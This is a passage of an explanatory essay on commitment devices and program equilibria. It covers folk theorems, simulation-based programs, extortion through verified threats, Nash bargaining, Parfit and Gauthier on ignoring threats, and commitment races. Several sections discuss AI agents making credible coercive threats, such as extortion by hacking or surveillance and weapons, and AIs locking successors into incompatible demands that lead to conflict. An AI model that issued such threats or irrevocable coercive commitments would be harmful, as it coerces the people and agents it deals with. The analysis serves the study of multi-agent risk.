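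It can, however, react to the player not having committed. If Row declines to commit in the harm game and refrains from harming, Column's device harms Row anyway because there is no matching commitment, and Row gets −5. The flexible lawyer in the divorce example treats a spouse without a lawyer the same way.

Row can therefore decline to commit, but Column's commitments still affect it. In the game without commitments, Column had no reason to harm anyone, and Row got 0. Row cannot restore that situation alone, because it also required Column to be uncommitted. The right to decline guarantees Row only the minimax payoff of −5.

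If both players decline, each gets 0, and neither gains by changing strategy. Duclaux and colleagues show more generally that every base-game equilibrium in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other. Commitments leave the good outcome of the harm game available, but add a great many bad ones.

### Harsher punishments

The range of bad outcomes grows if programs can punish more effectively. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows players to submit any program, including one with loops. The model discourages endless calculation by shrinking payoffs as a program's running time grows and giving nothing to a program that never finishes.

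If one player departs from the agreed program, the other's program runs the new one to see which action it will take, then picks the most damaging response. Players can therefore no longer protect themselves by being unpredictable. In the game with fighting styles, the punisher can now always match or avoid the other player's style as needed, so the floor falls from 2 to 1.

This makes worse equilibria possible. For example, the players could use a lottery in which both relinquish 40% of the time and otherwise fight with randomly chosen styles. They would each get 1.2 on average, or very slightly less because of running time, compared with 2 without commitments. In this game, being better able to read each other's programs lets the players hold each other to a worse result.

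The rule for handling contradictory commitments can be another source of punishment. Bastianello and Ismail study commitments that depend on the other players' actions, and assume that everybody gets the worst payoff in the game if no single outcome satisfies all the commitments. With four or more players, every combination of actions can then be an equilibrium, even one that gives somebody less than the minimax payoff, because the players can arrange their commitments so that anyone who deviates alone creates a contradiction and gets the worst payoff.

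Bastianello and Ismail therefore propose a stricter test, which an equilibrium passes only if no group of players can make a joint change that benefits all its members. The 80% harm equilibrium fails because both players would gain by agreeing to refrain. The lopsided deal still passes because no joint change would benefit both Row and Column.

### Possible but not necessarily likely

A folk theorem establishes which outcomes are possible, but not which of them players will reach. Kalai and colleagues present their work as a study of what is mathematically possible and leave to later research whether people would find such commitment devices natural.

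Players in the harm game seem unlikely to arrive at −4.8 each, because both would have to submit the same peculiar program and neither has any motive to introduce it. A player who expects the other simply to refrain would lose 1 by submitting it. It is also encouraging that, in the simulated populations of Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma generally became more common as programs had more information about each other. But those programs could only cooperate or defect outright, so none could offer a lopsided deal.

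Row has a motive to seek the lopsided deal, which gives it 0.6 more than mutual cooperation. If Column is convinced that Row has submitted its program and will not change it, Column's best reply is to accept a payoff of 0.2. Exploitation is therefore harder to dismiss as possible but unlikely than pointless harm is.

Players might also talk before they commit. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They would be unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but a short conversation would probably be enough. Oesterheld made the same point to Filan about programs, saying that one player can propose a program and ask the other to submit it too.

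Such talk should work well in the harm game, where nobody would propose a program that gives both players −4.8. It helps less when the players want different things. Row prefers the deal that gives it 2.6 and Column prefers the reverse, so they have to negotiate. If each then submits the program for its own favourite deal, the programs do not match and both players get 0.

### Programs that simulate each other

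Programs that compare texts can support almost any outcome, but more practical programs might support fewer. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, without examining its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result. The simulated opponent may start another simulation, but each layer has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the average chain is about twenty layers long.

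This program always cooperates with a copy of itself. It resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Players can adapt it to other games by changing how it responds to the simulated action. But its response normally depends on only one simulated action, which limits the equilibria it can support.

The lopsided deal is one of the deals that cannot be sustained here. Under that deal, Column always cooperates, although Row defects 60% of the time. Column's program will therefore often see Row defect when Row is keeping to the deal. A single defection looks the same when Row has departed from the deal, so the program has to cooperate whatever it sees. Row then gains by always defecting.

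If both players use programs of this kind, neither can get more than 2 in any equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row will cooperate some of the time only if Column's response makes up for what Row loses by cooperating. When that response depends on one action, cooperating every time is at least as good for Row as cooperating some of the time, and it gives Row at most 2. If Row never cooperates, Column has no reason to cooperate either.

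The harm equilibrium still exists, however. Suppose each program harms with probability 96% if it sees the other refrain and 76% if it sees the other harm, ignoring the small chance that it acts without checking the other. Two such programs harm each other 80% of the time and get −4.8 each. A player who always refrained would be harmed 96% of the time and also get −4.8. A player who always harmed would lose 1 from harming and 3.8 from being harmed, which again totals −4.8. Neither player can do better by switching, so these simple programs still allow pointless harm, even though they rule out exploitation.

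Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, designed programs that base their actions on a whole history of simulated play instead of one simulated action. Each program reads a list of random numbers until it reaches one below a small threshold. The position of that number determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the program is in. In the first round, the program acts without running any simulations. In later rounds, it produces the history by running all the programs on shortened versions of the list, which places them in earlier rounds. The simulations therefore always end.

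A program that can examine a history can tell permitted defections from others. For example, the players could agree that Row will cooperate in two particular rounds out of every five, so that defecting in either of those rounds breaks the agreement. If all the programs read the same list of random numbers, they can support every payoff combination that some lottery produces and that gives each player more than the minimax payoff. These combinations include both (2.6, 0.2) and (−4.8, −4.8), so the change that lets simulation support cooperation in more games also brings back the lopsided deal.

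If each program has its own private list, simulation supports fewer outcomes, but some of the outcomes it no longer supports are good. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. If one defects against two cooperators, the defector gets 14 and the other two get nothing. Any two pirates can enforce an equal split by each hiring a lawyer, which leaves each of the three with 9.

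The threat of hiring lawyers could in principle keep every pirate cooperating, since a defector would get 9 instead of 10. But suppose one pirate's program defects whenever a certain random number on its private list is below 0.75. That number stays the same throughout the program's own simulations, so the program defects in all of them or in none. The other two pirates simulate it with their own random numbers, and each detects a defection at most 75% of the time. Their detections are independent, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. The defector can get more than 10 on average whatever they do, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on when programs halt, no other programs that rely only on simulation can make it one without shared random numbers.

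Private lists do not limit simulation in this way if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. For these games, Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation can support every outcome that players can reach by randomising separately and that gives each of them more than the minimax payoff. Both the Prisoner's Dilemma used here and the harm game meet this condition. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, while harming always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and the other's by 5. Without shared random numbers, simulation can no longer support the pirates' cooperation, but it can still support both the lopsided deal and the mutual harm.

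## How one party uses a verified threat to extract payment

Extortion is simpler than the lopsided deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That deal requires two compatible programs, but a party that commits first can achieve extortion alone.

### The payment game

In the next game, A can harm B, which lowers A's payoff by 1 and B's by 5. B can pay A 3. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B keeps the money | B pays |
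|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| **A harms B** | −1, −5 | 2, −8 |

Without commitments, A does not harm B, because doing so would lower A's payoff by 1 whether or not B paid. B gains nothing by paying, so it keeps the money, and both get 0.

Now suppose A commits to harming B unless B pays, and B can verify the commitment before acting. B gets −3 by paying and −5 by keeping the money, so it pays and A gets 3. A loses nothing by making the threat, because it never has to carry it out.

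B can protect itself by committing never to pay before A makes a threat. If A verifies this commitment before deciding whether to threaten, it leaves B alone and both get 0, because a threat would bring in no money and would oblige A to spend 1 on harming B. Verification therefore favours whichever party commits first. If both commit without seeing what the other has done, A has to harm B, so A gets −1 and B gets −5.

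The minimax payoffs are 0 for A and −5 for B, so by Tennenholtz's theorem programs can support both the outcome in which B pays and the one in which A leaves B alone. Both outcomes are efficient, since a payment only moves money from B to A. B's only loss from successful extortion is the 3 it would have kept if A could not commit.

### Why an extortionist also needs promises

A's threat implies a promise to leave B alone after B has paid. This promise needs no enforcement in the payment game, because A would lose 1 by harming B. But A might demand another 3. If A can do the harm only once, B would lose 6 by paying twice and only 5 by refusing at the start. B would therefore refuse the first demand unless A could also commit to not making a second.

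Ransomware has a similar weakness. The attackers lock a victim's data and demand money to unlock it, but a victim who expects the data to stay locked anyway has no reason to pay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. This commitment is a promise of the same kind that honest traders need, which is why the paper calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use".

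AI agents might serve as commitment devices, since they can carry out instructions with complex conditions. Coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if coercers could make credible threats tied to complicated demands. Extortionists might also threaten to publish private information extracted by AI surveillance tools, or to hack an AI system that acts on someone's behalf.

An extortionist without a commitment device can try to build a reputation for carrying out threats. Hammond and colleagues point out that this requires absorbing the losses from carrying them out and then escaping punishment. A verified commitment makes even a first threat credible, so the extortionist doesn't need to build a reputation this way.

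### When threatening pays

A may have to decide whether to threaten without knowing which targets have committed to refuse. Suppose A demands *x* from every target, harming a target costs A *c*, and a share *q* of the targets will refuse. Each of the others pays *x*, while each refuser costs A *c*. A's average gain per target is therefore

(1 − *q*)*x* − *qc*.

A's average profit per target is positive when *q*, the share of targets who refuse, is below *x*/(*x* + *c*). In the payment game, this threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. Even if 70% of targets refuse, A gains an average of 0.9 per target from those who pay and loses 0.7 on those who refuse, for a profit of 0.2.

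A can raise the share of refusers needed to deter it by demanding more. An uncommitted target will pay anything below 5, and as the demand approaches 5, that share approaches five sixths. Lowering the cost of harm raises the share further. If harming a target cost A only 0.1, a demand for 3 would remain profitable until about 97% of targets refused. This lends some support to Hammond and colleagues' warning that better AI tools for attacking computer systems could make extortion cheaper and more widespread if defences do not improve as well.

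The next table shows what happens as more targets refuse, if A demands 3 and knows the share of refusers but not who they are.

| Share who refuse | A's gain per target | Payoff of each payer | Payoff of each refuser | Average payoff of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | −3 | – | −3 |
| 50% | 1 | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| 70% | 0.2 | −3 | −5 | −4.4 |
| 80% | 0 (A makes no threats) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Until the share of targets that refuse reaches the threshold, more refusals leave the targets worse off as a group. The refusers bear all of the extra loss, since each loses 2 more than it would by paying. Once the share passes the threshold, every target is safe, including those that would have paid. A target therefore gains from its own refusal only if that refusal pushes the share past the threshold, so each would rather let others refuse.

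Hammond and colleagues mention that a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives while building a reputation that saves more later. The people who die are not the people the policy saves, and Hammond and colleagues remark that such questions are often as much about principle as about consequences.

A conditional commitment could protect early refusers. Each target could sign a pledge to refuse that takes effect only when 80% of targets have signed. Signatories would lose nothing if the pledge fell short of 80%, and A would stop making threats if it could verify that the pledge had taken effect. But once the threats stopped, no single signatory would gain by staying in, so even a small burden of membership could lead some to leave until threats became profitable again.

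The problem disappears if A can check each target separately before threatening it, because A then threatens only the targets who would pay. Refusers get 0 and payers get −3, so every target gains 3 by refusing, whatever the others do. Refusing protects a target directly if A can read the refusal. Otherwise, it only makes threats slightly less profitable in general.

### Nash's model of bargaining with threats

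So far A has made a demand that B can only accept or reject. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) describes a milder situation, in which both parties commit to threats and then bargain. The mathematician John Nash modelled it in three steps:

1. Each party commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and each learns what the other has chosen.
2. Each party states a demand without seeing the other's.
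3. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. Otherwise they carry out their threats.

Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the outcome in which they carry out their threats. Suppose A threatens to harm B, B threatens to keep its money, and B can pay any amount *p*. If they fail to agree, A gets −1 and B gets −5. Compared with that outcome, a payment of *p* leaves A better off by *p* + 1 and B by 5 − *p*. The product (*p* + 1)(5 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 2, so B pays 2, A does not harm B, and each gains 3.

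Threatening to harm B strengthens A's position, even though carrying out the threat would also hurt A. In this game, the payment is half the difference between what A and B would get if they failed to agree. The threat lowers A's amount by 1 and B's by 5, which widens the difference by 4 and raises the payment by 2. A threat that would hurt both equally would not change the payment.

If B could harm A on the same terms, failure to agree would give both −6, and neither would pay the other. This fits the conjecture of Dafoe and colleagues that coercive gains tend to cancel out, but they cancel here only because A and B have equal power. If B could do A only half as much damage, with the same loss to itself, B would still have to pay A something.

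Nash's model is the benign case of bargaining under threat, because threats determine how the parties divide what they have but nobody carries them out. B still loses 2 compared with a world without commitments. A could extract up to 5 by committing first to a fixed demand, while B would lose nothing by committing first to refuse. The model excludes both moves, since neither party can fix its demand and show it to the other before the other has chosen.

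The result also depends on strong assumptions. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Their threats and final agreement must also be binding. If B underestimated how much the harm would hurt, or wrongly doubted that A was bound, it might hold out for too much and trigger the threat.

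Even with these assumptions, the bargaining step has many equilibria. For example, if each party is sure the other expects a payment of 4, neither gains by demanding anything else. An earlier version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) reached the solution in two ways, from general axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) developed a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue about how the players come to select one equilibrium. They applied similar reasoning to parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and argued that enforcing threats is much less of a problem for such parties than in Nash's single encounter.

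### People who ignore threats

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a hypothetical group of people who are *transparent*, meaning that they cannot deceive anyone, and who never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out threats even at a loss. The others would believe these threats because they could verify the person's disposition. The threat-fulfiller could then demand the largest share of any joint project, or even enslave others by threatening mutual destruction.

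Parfit's answer was to become a *threat-ignorer*, someone who ignores threats even when doing so is worse for them. A transparent threat-ignorer is like a B that has visibly committed never to pay. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten such a person, knowing that the threat could only lead to an act of harm that also left the threat-fulfiller worse off.

The value of each disposition depends on how many other people have it. Threat-fulfillers gain most when nobody ignores threats, and threat-ignorers gain most when everyone else is a threat-fulfiller. Ignoring threats can prevent a loss, but it cannot make anyone better off than they were before threats appeared. Trustworthiness can make people better off, because those who can rely on each other's promises can create new benefits.

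Parfit thought that each person would probably do better by becoming both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, whatever others did. But if everyone did this, they might all be worse off, because their threats would no longer work and somebody might still make one by mistake. The choice of dispositions can therefore have the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

He illustrated the risk with two transparent people on a desert island. One has a bomb and forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. The slave escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer. Later, the bomb's owner forgetfully threatens to set it off unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die.

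Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, because doing so was almost certain to end the slavery at little risk. But he thought the refusal itself was irrational, since it was disastrous for the person who refused and helped nobody. He called this "rational irrationality".

Where commitments can't be verified, people find it hard to prove that they ignore threats. Parfit observed that refusing to give in to a small threat is weak evidence of this, because someone who would give in to a large threat might accept a small loss to seem tougher. In the payment game, if B once let A break a window, B has not shown that it would accept a loss of 5.

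### Whether a failed threat is worth carrying out

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a good theory of rationality should not recommend a disposition and then condemn acting on it. He had used this principle to defend nuclear deterrence, arguing that if it was rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it was rational to retaliate when deterrence failed. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he withdrew this defence and distinguished threats from promises, which he called assurances.

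One of his examples concerns two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer with the earlier crop needs help now and offers to help the other in return, but he plans to move to Florida after the harvest and so has no reputation to protect. If this farmer sincerely gives his assurance and keeps it, he ends up better off than if he had never given it. The same is true of a successful promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

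Someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails, and doing so leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. For instance, A gets −1 by carrying out a failed threat but would have got 0 if he had made no threat. Gauthier concluded that a rational person would not carry out such a threat. A rational person who knew this could not sincerely make it either.

Gauthier's rule can also block useful promises. In another example, the farmer would have 5 without his neighbour's help. If he is helped and returns the help, he has an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0. His expected payoff from giving an unconditional assurance and keeping it is 6.4, so he gains by giving it. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, and under the rule he should break it. The neighbour gets 9 by not helping. If he helps, he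 gets 10 when the farmer keeps his word and 0 when the farmer doesn't. Because the assurance holds only 80% of the time, his expected payoff from helping is 8, so he declines.

To allow for such cases, Gauthier evaluated whole policies. A firm might rationally retaliate against every competitor that cuts prices, even if a single retaliation loses money, as long as the policy is profitable overall. By this reasoning, A could rationally carry out its failed threats if half of its targets refused, because the policy would still earn an average of 1 per target. Gauthier excluded *apocalyptic* threats, whose failure would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain. He also suggested that rational people might resist threat policies, which might make threats altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people.

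Gauthier's limit on apocalyptic threats applies to people who can reconsider once a threat has failed. A machine can remove that opportunity. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. The launch was not supposed to depend on anyone finding retaliation worthwhile at the time.

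In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replied to Gauthier by changing the island story. Suppose that ignoring threats once saved the slave's life, and that a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would now lead to freedom. Gauthier's revised view still seems to recommend refusing and dying, because the disposition to ignore threats has done more good than harm over the slave's life. Parfit found this impossible to accept.

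Parfit also revisited Schelling's case of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that a robber's threats will not work on him. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit argued that taking the drug was rational but burning the manuscripts was not, even though the madness that caused it was useful. MacIntosh (2022) criticised both the theory Gauthier had used to defend deterrence and the theory that replaced it.

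Much of this dispute has no practical effect on someone choosing a program, because Parfit and Gauthier agree that a visible disposition to ignore threats can be worth having, and a program can't change its response once it is submitted. The dispute matters for an agent that can still change its mind after seeing the threat.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some decision theorists think that even such an agent should refuse. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) contrasts *causal decision theory*, in which an agent considers only what its physical act would cause, with *functional decision theory*, in which it considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output. Those consequences include effects on anyone who has already predicted that output.

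Causal and functional decision theory give different advice when A reads B's code and threatens B only if B would pay. Once B has been threatened, paying gives B −3 and refusing gives −5, so causal decision theory recommends paying. A can foresee this, so A makes the threat. Functional decision theory instead compares the results of B's possible procedures. If B's procedure is to pay, A threatens B and B gets −3, whereas if it is to refuse, A doesn't threaten and B gets 0. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing, and B gets −5 only if A misreads the code and makes the threat anyway.

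*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes a related case for choosing a *policy*, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. An agent that waits for the blackmail letter and then picks the best remaining act will pay, while one that picks the best policy before any letter arrives will refuse. If somebody is about to steal the agent's source code, even a theory that evaluates acts one at a time may recommend that the agent pay for a chance to bind itself to refuse.

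This argument supports refusing a threat only if A's decision to threaten depends on B's policy. If A threatens everybody regardless of their policies, a single B gets −5 by refusing and −3 by paying, so functional decision theory recommends paying. It can instead recommend refusing if many targets use the same decision procedure. If A knows what share of targets will refuse, their common choice to refuse is enough to stop the threats when they make up 80% of all targets, but not when they make up half.

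B therefore has to know whether A's threat depends on B's policy, and the theory offers no general method for finding out. *Functional Decision Theory* describes working out such dependencies as perhaps the largest open problem in its field.

B might commit to refusing payment before it looks at what A has done. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online essay, proposed this, but its author later added a note about a possibly fatal flaw. B could do better by making an exception for opponents who bound themselves before they could learn of the exception. B loses 3 instead of 5 by paying such an opponent, and nobody who knows about the exception can exploit it. But if targets reason this way, A can still get paid by committing early, before it can learn of the exception.

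### Telling a threat from an offer

Anyone who plans to refuse threats needs a way to recognise them. The simplest rule is to refuse whenever somebody says "do this, or I will make you worse off than if you had done it", but this would also prevent the cooperation that conditional commitments make possible. The pledge "I will defect unless you cooperate" has the same form, and if Column refuses on principle to be moved by it, both players defect and get 0 instead of 2.

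B can have the same incentive to pay whether A makes a threat or offers a trade. Suppose that A can do B a service that costs A 1 and is worth 5 to B, and offers it for 3. B is 2 better off if it pays than if it refuses, as in the payment game, where paying 3 spares it a loss of 5. But if A knows that B will never pay, B gets 0 instead of −3 in the payment game, and 0 instead of 2 in the service game, because A does not provide the service. One possible test for a threat is therefore whether B would be better off if A had known from the start that B would refuse.

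*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, another online essay, distinguishes blackmail from ordinary bargaining by comparing the victim's options with a *default*, which is what would have happened without the demand. In blackmail both options are worse for the victim than the default, while in ordinary bargaining they are better. The essay acknowledges that the default is no longer available once somebody has made the demand, so one cannot tell from the remaining payoffs what it was.

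Philosophers who study coercion have looked for a similar baseline. According to the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), Robert Nozick used the normal and expected course of events. On this view, somebody makes a threat by arranging for an action to turn out worse for the other person than it normally would. Harry Frankfurt objected that this baseline is unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Long-running extortion causes the opposite problem. After years of forced labour on Parfit's island, the bomb is part of the normal course of events, so another day's demand would no longer count as a threat.

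Frankfurt instead proposed a *subtraction baseline*, which leaves out whatever the person making the proposal contributes. The merchant's higher price is still an offer because there would be no goods to buy without him. In the payment game, nobody would harm B if A were absent, so A's demand is a threat.

The next table compares this baseline with the default, which here means what would happen if the party making the demand could not commit. The disk-space example comes from Tennenholtz and the lane example from Gauthier. In the lake example, two factories use the same water and each can save money by polluting it, with the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the lane example, two neighbours maintain a shared lane, and one plans to stop because he knows the other needs the lane enough to maintain it alone.

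| Demand | If the party making it could not commit | If that party were absent |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay me or I will harm you" | Threat | Threat |
| "Open your disk space or I will close mine" | Offer | Offer |
| "Stop polluting or I will pollute too" | Offer | Threat |
| "Share the work or I will let the lane decay" | Threat | Offer |

The disk-space and lake examples have identical payoffs, but the subtraction baseline counts only the lake example as a threat. A programmer working alone would have no one else's disk space to use, so being refused it is no worse than the other programmer's absence. The lake would be cleaner without the other factory, so that factory's promise to pollute in return makes things worse than its absence would. A factory that used the subtraction baseline and refused every threat would keep polluting, and both factories would get 0 instead of 2.

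The default works well in the lake example, but in the lane example it protects the neighbour who wants to stop working. The other neighbour would maintain the lane alone if he could not commit, so his demand for help counts as a threat. Schelling's and Parfit's test is whether carrying out the threat would leave the party making it worse off, and it gives the same answers as the default in all four examples. A party that cannot commit will do only what benefits it at the time, so if it threatens something worse for the other party, carrying out that threat must also be worse for itself.

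Gauthier noted that retaliation can be inappropriate on moral or legal grounds as well as prudential ones. A rule about who owes work on the lane, or who may use the lake, could supply the missing baseline if both parties accepted it. Without such a rule, one factory may see its pledge as a fair offer while the other sees it as blackmail. If each has made a commitment based on its own view, both will keep polluting, even though each can read the other's commitment.

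## How incompatible commitments lead to conflict

The two factories clash because each bound itself before reading the other's commitment. A commitment binds the party making it immediately, but it influences the other side only once that side has verified it. If both parties commit before then, each learns of the other's commitment too late to respond.

The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a simple case. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Each needs time to verify the other's commitment, so both may lock in their demands before either has seen the other's. If they do, the demands add up to 120% and neither can back down. An AI that had seen the other's commitment in time could have settled for the remaining 40%.

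### A prize of 10

Suppose Row and Column are dividing a prize of 10. Each either commits to demanding 6 or waits, without seeing what the other does. If only one commits, it gets 6 and the other takes the remaining 4. If both wait, they get 5 each. If both commit, they fight and get nothing.

| | Column commits | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row commits** | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| **Row waits** | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

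This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Row does better to commit if Column waits (a payoff of 6 rather than 5) and to wait if Column commits (4 rather than 0). If neither party randomises, the game has two equilibria, each with one party committing and the other waiting. Both equilibria are efficient, but each party wants to be the one that commits, and nothing in the game determines which it will be.

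If the parties are alike and cannot assign the roles, the natural prediction is a third equilibrium, in which both randomise. Let *d* be the demand and *p* the probability that each party commits. Committing yields *d* if the other party waits, for an average of (1 − *p*)*d*. Waiting yields an average of *p*(10 − *d*) + 5(1 − *p*). A party will randomise only if these two amounts are equal, which requires

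*p* = (*d* − 5)/5.

For a demand of 6, each party commits with probability 1/5. Conflict occurs when both commit, which happens 4% of the time, and each party's expected payoff is 4/5 × 6 = 4.8. Larger demands make the outcome much worse.

| Demand | Chance that each party commits | Chance of conflict | Expected payoff of each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/5 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 2/5 | 16% | 4.2 |
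| 8 | 3/5 | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 4/5 | 64% | 1.8 |

A larger demand raises the reward for being the only one to commit. It also leaves less for a party that waits while the other commits, which gives the waiting party less to lose from a fight. If neither could commit, each would get 5, which is more than either can expect to get at any of these demands.

### When the parties choose their own demands

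Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, studied negotiators who can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. They found that the only symmetric equilibrium leads to disagreement with high probability. In every equilibrium where neither party randomises, one party gets the whole prize.

The reason is easy to follow with a prize of 10 and a commitment that costs 0.1:

1. Committing to 5 or less is worse than waiting. A party that waits gets 5 if the other waits too, and everything the other leaves if the other commits, and it saves the 0.1.
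2. Any commitment worth making is therefore for more than 5, so two commitments always clash. Committing pays only if the other party waits, and in that case demanding the full 10 pays most.
3. Each party is left with two sensible options, to wait or to demand everything. Waiting yields 5 if the other waits and 0 otherwise. Demanding everything yields 10 if the other waits and 0 otherwise, less the cost of 0.1.
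4. These options are equally good only if the other party waits 2% of the time. Each party therefore commits 98% of the time, conflict occurs 96% of the time, and each expects only 0.1.

Ellingsen and Miettinen placed no limits on side payments, but the parties still could not reach efficient compromises. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only alternative to costly conflict was for one party to have strong authority over the other.

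A 2008 model by the same economists suggests that commitments can do more damage when they sometimes fail. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, explains that in this model each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, and both parties always demand everything.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, that a party whose attempt fails gives way to one whose attempt succeeds, and that two failures lead to an equal split. If Column demands everything, Row averages 0.5 by waiting, because there is a 10% chance that Column's attempt will fail and they will get 5 each. If Row also demands everything, it has a 9% chance of getting 10 and a 1% chance of getting 5, which averages 0.95, or 0.85 after the cost of committing. Row's attempt is worthwhile because Column's might fail. Both therefore try to commit, and conflict occurs 81% of the time. The key finding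 of Miettinen's (2022) survey of such models, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, is that costly commitments with uncertain success may make inefficiency unavoidable.

### When backing down is possible

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) is the first formal model of Schelling's ideas about commitment in bargaining. In Dutta's restatement, both parties announce a demand at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns what it would cost to back down. With probability *q* the cost is more than the whole prize, so the party is stuck with its demand. Otherwise backing down is free. Each party then chooses whether to hold out or accept what the other has offered.

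Dutta proved, for a slightly simplified version of this model, that there is always an equilibrium in which the parties fail to agree with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement, because a party with only a small chance of being stuck with its demand is tempted to ask for more.

For example, suppose *q* is 20% and both parties plan to demand 5. If Row demands 6 instead, the possible results are as follows.

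| Who is stuck | Chance | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Only Row | 16% | 6 | 4 |
| Only Column | 16% | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 64% | 5.5 | 4.5 |

When neither party is stuck, both do best to back down. Row then takes the 5 that Column offered, Column takes the 4 that Row offered, and they share the remaining 1. Across all cases, Row averages 5.28 by overreaching, more than the 5 it would get by keeping to the plan. The equal split is therefore not an equilibrium, even though overreaching creates a 4% risk of losing everything.

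Dutta also found conditions under which the danger disappears. Political leaders who make public demands may not know how much backing down will hurt them, but both sides soon learn this from polls and rallies. In Dutta's model of such cases, the harm from backing down can take any value over a range, and both parties learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A larger demand then has a new drawback, because it leaves less for the other party to accept and so makes them more likely to hold out. This is enough to rule out disagreement in equilibrium if both parties face the same harm, or if the harms they face are independent and high enough on the whole.

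This more hopeful result depends on the parties being able to weigh the cost of backing down against the other side's offer. A program that can never change its demand cannot do this, so the models with irrevocable commitments describe it better.

Adding parties can ease or worsen conflict, depending on how many of them must agree to a deal. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines groups whose members can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a chosen amount. If a deal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, because the majority can leave out a member who demands too much. This isn't possible when only two parties are dividing a prize, since each needs the other's consent.

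### What people did in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested how people use binding commitments. They asked 288 students in Jena, Germany, to divide 12 euros in pairs, with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. In each pair, the proposer suggested a split and the responder set the smallest share they would accept. If they didn't agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

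In one version, both students first committed at the same time to a minimum share, and incompatible commitments ruled out a deal. In a second version only the responder could commit, and in a third nobody could. Theory predicted that responders who could commit would demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer no better off than without a deal. No responder did this. Most commitments were close to an equal split, and they were closest when both students could commit. In late rounds, almost every pair reached a deal when commitments were available, but pairs still often failed to agree when nobody could commit.

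These results are encouraging but do not directly test the models in which both parties demand everything. Commitments in the experiment were free and never failed, and the proposer had nothing to gain by making one, because by staying flexible they could still claim whatever the responder had not demanded.

The students also seem to have shared an idea of what was fair. They could have split the whole 12 euros equally, for 6 each, or split the gain from reaching a deal, which would have given the proposer 7 and the responder 5. If proposers had committed to 7 and responders to 6, those pairs would have failed to agree. They avoided this because so many on both sides chose 6.

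Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) that varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. Learning of it did not change how responders committed. People may therefore fail to use verified information even when they get it in time.

### The race to commit first

So far, neither party could act before the other. In the prize game, if Row commits to demanding 6 and Column verifies this before deciding, Column will take 4. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that the advantage of committing first can start a *commitment race*, in which each party tries to commit before the other.

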